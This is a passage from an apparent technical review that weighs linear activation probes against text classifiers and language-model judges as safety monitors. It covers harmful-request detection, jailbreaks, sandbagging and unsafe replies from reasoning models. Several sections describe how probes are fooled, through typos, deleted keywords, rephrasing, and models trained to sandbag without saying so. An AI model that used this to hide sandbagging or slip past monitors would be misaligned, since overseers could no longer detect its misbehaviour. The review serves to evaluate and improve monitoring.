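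Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper reports that the probes' performance collapsed on new data, but it tests naive Bayes only on prompts from the training sources. Its results therefore can't show whether the probes transferred better or worse than a classifier based on word counts. Tsatsos, citing the version published in 2026, reports that both kinds of classifier failed to generalise.

In medicine, a text-only classifier beat the probes. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, studied whether a model's activations show how strong the evidence is for a medical claim. He took 20,611 claims, each with one of four evidence grades, and trained probes on 22 open models. Averaged over the four grades, the AUROC for separating one grade from the other three was 0.718 for the median probe, 0.757 for the best probe, and 0.789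 for a TF-IDF classifier on words and characters.

A classifier given both the activations and the text classifier's score scored lower than the text classifier alone in all 22 models, by 0.056 on average. This doesn't prove that the activations contain no information beyond the text classifier's score. The combined classifier could have matched the text classifier by ignoring every other input, so its lower score shows that fitting thousands of other coordinates added noise. A fairer test would combine only the probe's score and the text classifier's score.

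Other results in the study support the same conclusion more directly. Tayebi Arasteh took pairs of claims with different grades and measured how often each classifier put them in the right order. The probes were right 8 to 9 percentage points less often than the text classifier, whether the two claims had similar or dissimilar wording. When he trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, the probes averaged 0.520, close to chance. Much of this is because nearly all claims with the lowest grade came from a single database of trial reports, so vocabulary typical of the database predicted the grade.

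The probes did beat a classifier trained on length, hedging words and word frequency, by 0.113. Someone who used only that baseline would have concluded that the activations represent the strength of evidence. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the highest probe score, so the task apparently didn't require a large model's knowledge. However, every probe used only the final token of the claim, while the text classifier used all the words. Pooling over the whole claim might have narrowed the gap between the probes and the text classifier.

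### Data sets on which the probe wins

XSTest makes it hard to identify unsafe requests from alarming words, because its safe and unsafe prompts share them. For example, the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has the unsafe counterpart "How can I kill a person?" The safe prompts come in ten types, such as figurative language, historical events and words with a second meaning. Tsatsos merges the types into eight groups, each with safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts. He tests a classifier on each group after training it on the other seven, so it can't succeed by having already seen that group's alarming words.

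Under these conditions, single words gave an average AUROC of 0.679, words with word pairs 0.680 and character n-grams 0.728. Prompt length gave an average of 0.508, but its AUROC ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 across the eight groups. Unsafe prompts were longer in some groups and shorter in others, so there was no consistent relationship between length and safety for a classifier to learn.

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models, which have no chat training. The probes beat the character classifier in every group on every model. He then tested them on 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and on two sets of prompts from OR-Bench: 1,319 that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation judged safe, and 655 that it judged toxic. The OR-Bench AUROCs in the table measure how well each probe separates the toxic prompts from the safe ones. The character classifier trained on XSTest scored 0.640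 on this comparison. The flag rates use each probe's default threshold.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest: probe's AUROC | 0.878 | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.931 |
| XSTest: margin over text | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.171 | 0.203 |
| OR-Bench: probe's AUROC | 0.747 | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.840 |
| OR-Bench: margin over text | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Toxic prompts flagged | 67% | 59% | 70% | 81% |
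| Harmless but alarming prompts flagged | 29% | 35% | 42% | 29% |
| Ordinary instructions flagged | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |

Tsatsos concludes from the false alarms on harmless prompts that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt looks. Some of these false alarms may come from debatable labels, since OR-Bench's own moderation decided which prompts were safe. For Llama, the uncertainty intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlap, so the two may perform equally well.

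Thresholds transferred worse than rankings. Tsatsos also set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but at that threshold the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. These thresholds must be above the default of zero, because they flag far fewer toxic prompts than the default does. That suggests he set them using the probes' scores on their own training prompts, since such scores tend to be extreme. Thresholds set on held-out prompts would probably have transferred better.

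The study mainly tested whether a probe trained on a base model still works on models derived from it. When Tsatsos applied the probes to two successors of each model, the AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and 0.027. But on the successors that had learned from another model's reasoning, the share of harmless but alarming prompts that the probes flagged rose to between 38% and 68%. A text classifier avoids this problem because its scores don't depend on the model.

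Part of the probes' margin on XSTest comes from what their underlying models learned about language in pretraining. The text classifiers were trained on about 400 prompts at a time, so word counts give them no information about a word that first appears in the held-out group. A language model was trained on many uses of that word. Sentence embeddings carry similar information, but they aren't among Tsatsos's four text inputs. His results therefore show that the probes beat word and character counts on XSTest, but not whether they would beat a small embedding model.

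Training data also explains why Tsatsos's results differ sharply from those of Wang and colleagues, whose probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. In their training sets, alarming words appeared mainly in the malicious class. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, where those words appear in both classes, so his probes had to use other information.

The probes in *Regime-Conditional Verification* are used to find unsafe items that a safety classifier has already passed. The classifier has caught many of the items with blatant wording, so word counts are less useful for finding the rest. This may explain why the text classifier did worse than the probe in every comparison. A probe given only the safety classifier's confidence also caught fewer of the missed items in every comparison, by 9 to 49 percentage points.

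The shares of missed items caught may exaggerate the difference in ranking ability. The system reverses a verdict when the estimated probability of an error exceeds one half. A well-calibrated classifier with weaker evidence gives fewer extreme probabilities, so it crosses that threshold less often even if it ranks items reasonably well. Comparing detection rates at the same false positive rate would separate ranking ability from the effect of the threshold.

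### How far the vocabulary gives the label away

These groups of results differ mostly because of their data. Word counts do nearly as well as the probe when harmful and harmless texts come from separate collections, each with its own vocabulary. The probe can do better if the same words appear in both classes or another filter has removed the obvious cases. Lee and Kondor's study shows this range within a single set of experiments. Their text classifier uses up to 10,000 single words and word pairs. The probes come from Qwen2.5-7B, and the last two columns give their scores after transfer to other models without labels. All figures are AUROCs.

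| Concept | TF-IDF | Probe on its own model | Moved to Qwen2.5-3B | Moved to Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Moderation | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 |

For jailbreaking, the text classifier scores slightly higher than the probe on the probe's own model, because every jailbreak in the test set contained at least one of the 50 most predictive words. The probe's largest advantage, 0.141, is on sentiment, where the task is to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. Lee and Kondor attribute this to negation and sarcasm, which depend on how words combine. Their classifier included word pairs, so it could learn that "not bad" is positive, but only if that pair occurred often enough in training.

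Even when a text classifier scores low, a probe may not beat it by much, or at all. TF-IDF scored lower on moderation than on toxicity, yet the probe beat it by only 0.016. On medical evidence, TF-IDF was well below the maximum score, and the probes still did worse. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored just 0.640, and Llama's probe scored only 0.03 higher. In these cases the probes found little beyond the words, either because the activations don't represent the property linearly or because the training examples didn't allow the probe to separate the property from surface cues.

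Kazei's rule credits activations only with the probe's margin over the strongest text baseline. On Lee and Kondor's jailbreaking data, the activations would get no credit despite the probe's AUROC of 0.974, because a text baseline does at least as well. On sentiment, where the probe's AUROC is 0.975, they would get a credit of 0.141, provided that no stronger text baseline closed the gap.

Researchers can also see which words the classifier relies on by listing the twenty or so largest positive and negative weights in the logistic regression. If "bomb" and "steal" are at the top, the classifier is responding to topics associated with harm. It may carry over to new prompts, but it will also flag harmless questions about those topics. If "what" and "write" are at the top, the two collections differ in sentence form, and a probe trained on the same prompts could learn that difference too.

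## Tests that remove or balance the telling words

Two detectors can get the same score on a test set while responding to different cues. Suppose every harmful prompt in a data set begins with "How to" and names a weapon, and no harmless prompt does either of these things. A detector that responds to weapon names and one that responds to "How to" would both score 100%, and no result on that test set could distinguish them. For the same reason, the near tie between word counts and the probes that Wang and colleagues trained doesn't show which cues the probes used.

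Two accurate detectors agree on most examples even if they use different cues. If their accuracies are a and b, they agree on at least a fraction a + b − 1 of the examples, because they can only disagree where one of them is wrong. Two detectors with 95% accuracy therefore agree on at least 90% of the examples. Shared errors are more informative than overall agreement. If the errors were independent, both detectors would be wrong on about 0.25% of the examples, so a much larger overlap suggests a common cue, although mislabelled examples also produce shared errors.

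A researcher can separate the cues by changing one and keeping the other. "How to bake bread" keeps the opening but doesn't mention a weapon, so the two detectors give different answers. Researchers apply this idea to probes in four ways: they delete the telling words, replace them, write pairs of texts that share them, or test on texts that don't contain them.

### Deleting the telling tokens

The researcher deletes the telling tokens and reruns the model on the remaining text. If the probe detects harmful requests, these tokens are the alarming words that a text classifier weights heavily. If it detects the model's own misbehaviour, they are usually the instruction to misbehave or the model's announcement of it.

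*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a study listed at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, filtered such tokens in three settings: sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), sycophancy and bias. The telling text included system prompts and the model's written reasoning. Filtering lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. Researchers already filter text this way when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output. If they compare such a monitor with a probe whose input is unfiltered, the probe has evidence that the monitor lacks.

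The same study also trained models to show the behaviour without stating it. On these models, the probes' AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, down from 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.58 for bias, down from 0.74. This test needs no edited text, but it changes the model as well as the wording. A model trained to sandbag may represent sandbagging differently from one prompted to sandbag, and a probe trained on prompted examples could fail for that reason. The results are strong evidence that such probes would miss sandbagging that the model doesn't state, but weaker evidence that the activations contain no sign of it.

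*The Illusion of Intent*, also listed at ICML 2026, reports an even larger fall. When the researchers removed highly predictive words, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. A probe with no signal would have an AUROC of 0.5, so a figure below 0.10 means the probes scored the harmless prompt higher than the malicious one in more than 90% of pairs.

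An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe's score is 5 points for each alarming word plus 0.1 for every word in the prompt. Malicious prompts have 10 words, two of them alarming, so they score 11. Harmless prompts have 20 words, none alarming, so they score 2. The AUROC is 1.0. After the researcher deletes the alarming words, the malicious prompts score 0.8 and the harmless ones still score 2, so the AUROC is 0. The probe did depend on the alarming words, but it also depended weakly on prompt length, which gave the harmless prompts higher scores once those words were gone.

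The reversal in *The Illusion of Intent* may have had a different cause, such as remaining words that the probe associates with harmless prompts. Either way, a reversed probe is useless as a monitor, because nearly any threshold that catches attacks flags an even larger share of harmless prompts. Flipping its sign wouldn't help, since it would then fail on ordinary prompts. But its scores still separate the classes well, so they can't support the claim that the activations contain nothing beyond the deleted words. To test that claim, a researcher would retrain the probe and a text classifier on the edited prompts. If both do well, the edit itself may have made one class easy to identify, for example by shortening its prompts or breaking their grammar.

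Deletion also needs a sham edit for comparison, in which the researcher deletes an equal number of neutral words from fresh copies of the same prompts. If the sham edit lowers the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.95 and deleting the telling words lowers it to 0.60, damage to the text accounts for only a small part of the second drop. Small edits can matter a good deal. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of probes for malicious requests, is subtitled "How Ordinary Typos Break Probes".

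### Replacing the harmful content

A researcher can also replace the telling word with a harmless one and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged. The correct label then changes from harmful to harmless, and the test is whether the probe's answer changes too.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite four collections of malicious prompts in this way, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes, trained on the original malicious prompts and benign prompts from Alpaca or Dolly, were 98.6% to 100% accurate on the original data and 8.0% to 37.0% accurate on the cleaned prompts.

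These two accuracies measure different things. The original test data contained both classes, but the cleaned set contains only harmless prompts, so its accuracy is the share of them that the probe correctly classified as harmless. An accuracy of 8% means that the probe flagged 92% of the harmless prompts. The paper is not quite consistent about this. According to one passage, a probe that understands harm should score much lower on the cleaned prompts, which makes sense only if accuracy means the share flagged. But in the discussion of the next experiment, higher accuracy means that the probe correctly recognises more benign text.

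In that experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to remove their instruction-like phrasing but keep their harmless content. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the probes classified as harmless, with Alpaca as the benign training data.

| Model | AdvBench, cleaned | AdvBench, cleaned and paraphrased | HarmBench, cleaned | HarmBench, cleaned and paraphrased |
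|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.4 | 82.7 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 96.0 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.4 | 99.8 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The content was harmless in both versions, so the phrasing changed the probes' predictions. The main probes were support vector machines, a common alternative to logistic regression. On Gemma, logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly, labeling roughly 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts as harmless.

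The result also suggests that the probes and the naive Bayes classifiers may have used different cues to reach similar scores. A word-count classifier that relied on "bomb" would have labeled "make a bread" safe, while one that relied on "how to make" would have flagged it. Wang and colleagues ran the cleaned prompts only through probes, so their experiment can't show whether naive Bayes would have flagged them.

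A complete design would cross content with phrasing, as Devbunova crossed context with format, by adding harmful content in new phrasing. If the probes classified those prompts as harmless too, their recovery on the paraphrased set would only show that they classify anything unlike their malicious training prompts as harmless. This is quite likely, given their low detection rates on new collections of harmful requests.

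Most of the cleaned prompts also seem to be edited copies of training prompts. MaliciousInstruct has 100 prompts, so a held-out fifth would contain 20. The share cleared could then only be a multiple of 5%, but the reported shares include 11%, 17% and 37%. Unless these are averages over several splits, the test included cleaned versions of prompts the probe had trained on. A probe that has memorised "make a bomb" as malicious may flag "make a bread" because the two are nearly identical. A better test would clean only held-out prompts.

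The lowest figures, from JailbreakBench, may also have been calculated with the benchmark's 100 harmless requests counted as malicious. They include 13.5% and 16.5%, but its 100 harmful requests alone would give only whole percentages.

The replacement words can be odd, and some may still carry the harmful meaning. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for harmless words that sound or look like the harmful ones, giving examples such as "book" for "bomb" and "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Language models handle misspellings well, so a model may process "lauder" much like "launder", and a probe that flags it may still be responding to the content. When Wang and colleagues asked the language models whether the original prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. Asking the same question about the cleaned prompts would show whether a competent reader finds them harmless.

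### Pairs that share their vocabulary

A matched pair is two texts that use mostly the same words but have different labels. XSTest, for example, pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Someone writes both texts in full, so neither contains gaps or strange substitutions.

Such pairs are especially useful in fields where experts and attackers use the same terms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in biology, where probes that score a text as it unfolds often flag benign prompts that contain sensitive terms. The paper's remedy encourages the probe to combine evidence from several parts of the text before flagging it.

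Texts on the same topic can still differ in telling words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) trains a probe for harmful intent on pairs with identical topics and argues that the probe therefore can't rely on topical keywords and isolates the intent to harm. The design rules out topical keywords, but it doesn't establish that the probe isolates intent, because a probe can learn any other difference that recurs across the pairs. For example, if the harmful version often ends in "without getting caught", a phrase check would separate the pairs too. Researchers therefore need to run the text baselines on matched pairs as well.

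Pairs also allow a more specific score than AUROC, namely the share of pairs in which the harmful text scores higher:

pair accuracy = (number of pairs with score(harmful) > score(harmless)) / (number of pairs).

Suppose the scores in three pairs, with the harmful text first, are 5 and 4, 3 and 2, and 1 and 0. The pair accuracy is 100%, but the AUROC is 0.67 because harmless texts in earlier pairs outscore harmful texts in later ones. The probe responds to the difference within every pair, but it responds more strongly to the topic. The AUROC reflects how a monitor with a single threshold would perform, so both figures are worth reporting.

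*The Illusion of Intent* tested probes on pairs of benign and malicious prompts that share vocabulary and found further weaknesses. In a pilot, training on such pairs made the probes substantially more robust. The improvement alone doesn't show that the probes learned to detect intent, because paired training also helped the text classifiers in *The Entanglement Wall*.

An even harder test uses words that point to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes that predict what a user's query requires. Each query has three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change in the outside world, such as a booking. One misleading query states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, then asks how many it lists. The report's title suggests a need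 for live data, but the answer is in the query.

GPT-5 wrote the candidate queries. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled them without seeing the intended labels, and checked that each was natural, unambiguous and misleading in an identifiable way. Choo and colleagues kept 220 queries and finalised the set before testing anything on it. They didn't select queries by whether the text baselines got them wrong, since doing so would have guaranteed the probes an advantage. The probes and baselines trained on the same 1,600 ordinary queries. The table shows how often each got all three labels right. For the probes, it gives the range across four language models.

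| Detector | Main test, 920 queries | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character n-grams | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes' margin over the best text baseline grew from 7–9 percentage points on the main test to 20–24 points on the misleading queries. For the label that the wording was meant to obscure, Llama 3.1 8B's probes were right 79% of the time and the baselines about 62%. On queries worded to disguise whether processing was needed, the probe was right 67% of the time and the word-count classifier only 44%, which is below chance.

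These results are good evidence that a probe can find something that simple text classifiers miss. But the probes' accuracy also fell by 30 to 34 points, so the misleading words affected them too. The labels also describe tool use, not harm. Sentence embeddings are a harder baseline to beat than word counts alone, but the embedding model dates from 2022 and is much smaller than the four language models, so some of the probes' margin may come from the language models' better general understanding of language.

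### Holding out keywords

Keyword holdout selects which texts to use and leaves their wording unchanged. In its strict form, the telling words in the test set never occur in the training set, so no classifier can have learned to associate them with a label during training. The held-out XSTest groups that Tsatsos used come close to this. A looser form removes every test text that contains a telling word but leaves the training set unchanged.

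Lee and Kondor used the looser form. For each concept, they listed the 50 single words most predictive in their TF-IDF classifier and dropped every test text that contained any of them. They also built balanced test sets in which the two classes had similar vocabulary. The probe is the one they moved from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-3B without new labels. The table gives AUROCs, and the scores on the full test sets differ slightly from those in their earlier comparison.

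| Concept | Detector | Full test set | Keyword texts dropped | Similar vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | TF-IDF | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
| | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Sentiment | TF-IDF | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Moderation | TF-IDF | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |
| Jailbreaking | TF-IDF | 0.982 | – | 0.828 |
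| | Probe | 0.934 | – | 0.778 |

On toxicity and sentiment examples containing none of the 50 keywords, the probe kept most of its AUROC, while the text classifier lost about 0.15. A probe that only recognised those words would have lost AUROC too. No jailbreaks could be scored this way because they all contained at least one keyword. When both classes had similar vocabulary, the text classifier still beat the probe on jailbreaking by 0.05.

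The keyword test puts the text classifier at a disadvantage because the 50 words came from its own weights. Dropping the texts that contain a detector's best evidence will nearly always hurt that detector most. A fairer test would also remove the words from the text classifier's vocabulary and retrain it, so it could give more weight to the remaining words.

Dropping texts with alarming words removes harmless texts that tend to cause false alarms, along with the obvious harmful ones. This may be why the probe's AUROC rose on toxicity and moderation. The rise on moderation is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 1.0, probably because few positive examples remained.

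Balancing the vocabulary only partly removed lexical shortcuts. TF-IDF still scored between 0.706 and 0.831 on the balanced sets, although Lee and Kondor describe them as eliminating such shortcuts entirely. On sentiment, balancing lowered its score by only 0.014. Researchers who balance vocabulary should therefore test the result with a text classifier and treat its score as the level the probe has to beat.

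### Which design answers which objection

A probe's failure on altered text may not show a flaw in the probe, for two reasons. First, the altered text may be unlike anything the probe trained on, and the probe may fail for that reason alone. Second, deleting words may also delete the property that the probe is supposed to detect. For example, "How do I make a bomb" is no longer a request for a bomb once "bomb" is deleted, so a probe is right to give the remaining text a low score.

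| Design | Is the text unlike ordinary text? | Does the label still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting tokens | Often, because of gaps and broken sentences | Doubtful if the label describes the text, but safe if it describes what the model did |
| Replacing content | Sometimes, because of odd substitutions | It changes on purpose, and someone has to check the new one |
| Matched pairs | No, if the writer makes both texts natural | Yes, because the writer chose the words to fit it |
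| Keyword holdout | No, because nobody edits the texts | Yes, but the remaining examples may be unusual |

The objection that deleting words changes a text's meaning is strong against *The Illusion of Intent*, where the label describes the request and the deleted words may have contained the malicious part. It is weaker against *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, where the label describes what the model did. If a model sandbagged, that label stays correct after the researcher deletes the model's announcement from the transcript. When the label describes the text, the researcher can have people or a language model relabel the edited texts, then score the probe against the new labels.

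A cipher changes the spelling of every word but keeps the meaning. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* reports that probes trained on base models reached AUROCs of up to 0.989 on models fine-tuned with character-level ciphers. These probes can't have depended on the original strings, but they could still have been responding to individual alarming words, because a model that has learned a cipher may represent the enciphered "bomb" much as it represents the plain word.

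These tests don't show what a different probe could detect in the same activations. Wang and colleagues trained their probes on malicious and benign prompts with different phrasing, so nothing in training penalized relying on the phrasing. Half of Choo and colleagues' training queries came from scenarios that each included all eight combinations of labels, which made the topic a poor predictor of the labels. Adding cleaned prompts labeled "harmless" to the training set, then testing on new prompts in both original and cleaned form, would show whether a linear probe can separate harmful content from its phrasing. A text classifier trained on the same prompts would show how much of that separation requires activations.

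## What a probe must add to a text monitor

Strictly speaking, no probe result requires activations, because the model computes them from the text. Let X be everything the model has read so far, including the system prompt and any reasoning it has already written. Let h(X) be the activations and Y the label. By the *data-processing inequality*, a basic result in information theory,

I(h(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

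where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality holds even if Y is the model's own future behaviour. What the model writes next depends on X and on random draws that haven't happened yet, so the activations can't reflect those draws.

The inequality applies only to a monitor that reads all of X. A probe can easily beat a monitor that reads only the reply if the activations also depend on a system prompt.

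The inequality also assumes a reader with unlimited skill, and real text monitors are far weaker. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem by giving every distinct sentence its own number. The number has the same mutual information with any label as a language model's vector for the sentence, but a simple classifier can't use it to predict the labels of new sentences. They conclude that probing should measure how accessible the label is to a limited classifier.

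### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a definition. It starts with a family V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor f turns an input x into probabilities for the possible labels. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach:

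H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y), over all f in V.

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input, and usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that an extra input never makes the best prediction worse. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the input can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds no mutual information, but an ordinary text classifier can learn far more from the decrypted version. A language model can similarly make the information in a prompt easier to use.

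An invented data set shows how this works. It contains equal numbers of four reviews, "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", and the label is whether the review is negative. Let a be 1 if the review contains "bad" and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for "not". A review is negative if it contains exactly one of these words. Logistic regression on a and b gives every review a probability of one half, so the usable information is 0 bits, although the words fully determine the label. Suppose that one activation coordinate, c, is 1 for "not bad" and 0 otherwise. On its own, c provides 0.31 bits. With all three inputs, logistic regression can use a + b − 2c, which is 1 for negative reviews and 0 for positive ones, so the usable information is 1 bit.

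A linear probe can also miss information that the model has. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may have high mutual information with a label but encode it in such a nonlinear form that a simple classifier can use little of that information.

The definition uses the best predictor in the family, which a researcher with few examples may not find. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error, but it's too loose for small data sets. With 450 prompts, 90% confidence and predicted probabilities of at least 5%, one of the bound's two terms is already about 1 bit, which is the entire uncertainty of a balanced yes-or-no label. Researchers therefore have to rely on held-out scores.

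### Measuring what activations add to a baseline

The margin over text is a simple subtraction, in which the probe sees only the activations and the text classifier sees only the text features. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues propose, gives both classifiers the text features:

score(text features and activations) − score(text features).

In the review example, simple subtraction gives 0.31 bits and conditional probing gives 1 bit. Conditional probing gives more because the activations only need to contain the information missing from the words. Simple subtraction can be negative even when the activations contain useful information that the text features don't.

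Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit the layers of ELMo that Hewitt and Liang had compared. When they subtracted the result for plain word vectors from each layer's result, the first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech and the second had 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half the gap between the layers came from information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, a later model, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech faded in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the part missing from the word vectors persisted much deeper. For sentiment, both methods showed the same trend across layers.

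Small safety data sets make conditional probing harder. Thousands of noisy coordinates can drag the combined classifier below the text classifier, as happened in Tayebi Arasteh's study of medical evidence. A safer version uses only two inputs, the text classifier's score and the probe's score:

1. Score each training example with a text classifier and a probe that didn't train on it.
2. Fit a logistic regression to these pairs of scores.
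3. On the test examples, compare it with a logistic regression on the text score alone.

This version can underestimate what the activations add. In the review example, the text classifier gives every review the same score, so adding the probe's score recovers only 0.31 bits of the 1 bit available.

The result also depends on the choice of text features. If the text classifier counted word pairs, "not bad" would be one of its features and c would add nothing. A gain over a classifier that counts single words could therefore come from something that a slightly better text classifier would also find.

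### What a tie with a text monitor means

To support a claim about what the model represents, a probe must either add something to the strongest text baseline or succeed on texts where such baselines score at chance. If a probe and a text monitor perform equally well, the case for deploying the probe depends on how much the text monitor costs to run.

| The probe ties with | As evidence about the model | As a monitor |
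|---|---|---|
| A phrase list | No evidence of anything beyond the phrases | No saving in cost, and people can read and correct the list more easily |
| A word-count classifier | No evidence of anything beyond the vocabulary | Little or no saving, and the text classifier still works after a change of model |
| A large language model as judge | Some evidence, if the simpler baselines score lower | A large saving, if the activations are already available |

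A keyword detector is good enough for the traffic on which it works, and a probe that only matches its performance there adds nothing. The detector may fail when users change their wording, as Khan and colleagues' rules did. But a probe can depend on the same words, so both need testing on reworded texts.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found such a case with a probe for conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probe flagged a harmless question about picking up a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when they removed the word "emergency". Ethical-sounding language could also cause errors, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering". They had already used a word-count classifier to remove training examples dominated by words that gave away the label, so filtering the training data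 didn't fully solve the problem.

### Probes against language-model judges

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations, using activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on six other datasets, which included medical notes, tool use and attempts to elicit harmful replies. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%, but the probe needed roughly a millionth of the computation.

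One of the strongest judges was Llama 3.3 70B itself, prompted to classify each conversation. This gives some support to the objection that a probe's losing to a strong text model shows little, because such a model also represents meaning. The judge used the model's full computation and an instruction describing the task, while the probe used one layer from a run without that instruction. The probe's lower score shows that it didn't extract everything the model could compute, but it doesn't show that the probe relied on surface cues. Word counts and matched pairs are better tests for surface cues.

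The objection matters less when an operator is choosing which monitor to deploy. If the judge catches 55% of cases and the probe 43%, an operator who chooses the probe will catch fewer cases, whatever the reason for the gap.

Labels can favour either probes or judges in these comparisons. GPT-4o labelled McKenzie and colleagues' training and test data, and a prompted language model may classify high-stakes text similarly, which could give the judges an advantage. The probes overtook the best prompted judge after further training on examples from the test collections' development sets. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the fine-tuned judges the same examples, so this result doesn't show that probes benefit more from them.

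*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for probes. Chan, Yong and Bach gave harmful requests to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they reply, and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the reply would be safe. The text monitors included GPT-4.1-nano, a fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier, and the benchmarks' own harmfulness classifiers. The table covers StrongReject's 313 harmful requests. Both of its metrics treat safe replies as the class to detect. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate at a given threshold, and average precision measures how well a monitor ranks safe replies above unsafe ones.

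| Model | Probe, F1 | Best text monitor, F1 | Probe, average precision | Best text monitor, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe had the highest F1 on all three models, but on two of them a text classifier had equal or better average precision. Some of the F1 advantage on those two models may come from where the thresholds were set. The harmfulness classifiers judged whether the reasoning was harmful and were not trained to predict whether a safe reply followed. ModernBERT was trained to predict this but did poorly. A word-count classifier would have been a useful addition because it can learn from few examples.

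Chan and colleagues also compared the monitors with seven graduate students on 60 examples. The probe beat the students and GPT-4.1, even when GPT-4.1 received the probe's 100 training examples in its prompt. Students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, and interviews suggested that they had picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

On requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues found that the best language-model judges did slightly better than the probes. They averaged error rates over nine test sets, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.21%, compared with 2.50% for the best probe trained without long prompts and 3.71% for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They write that this probe beat all the language models, but their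 table shows that Flash and Pro did better. The uncertainty is large enough that the probe may be equally good, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Adding long prompts to the training data brought another probe to 2.38%, but training then cost 22 times as much.

### Using a probe to decide when to run a judge

A developer can run the probe on everything and send only some texts to the judge. If the probe costs c₁ per text, the judge costs c₂, and the probe passes on a fraction f of texts, the average cost is

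c₁ + f · c₂.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic studied such cascades in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, using prompts that sought information about biological weapons. Suppose the judge uses as much compute as the monitored model, the probe uses 0.1% of that, and 5% of texts go on to the judge. The cascade then uses 5.1% of the compute needed to judge every text. In their experiments, the best first stages cut compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance. Their compute figures for probes are partly illustrative, because the true figures depend on confidential details of the model.

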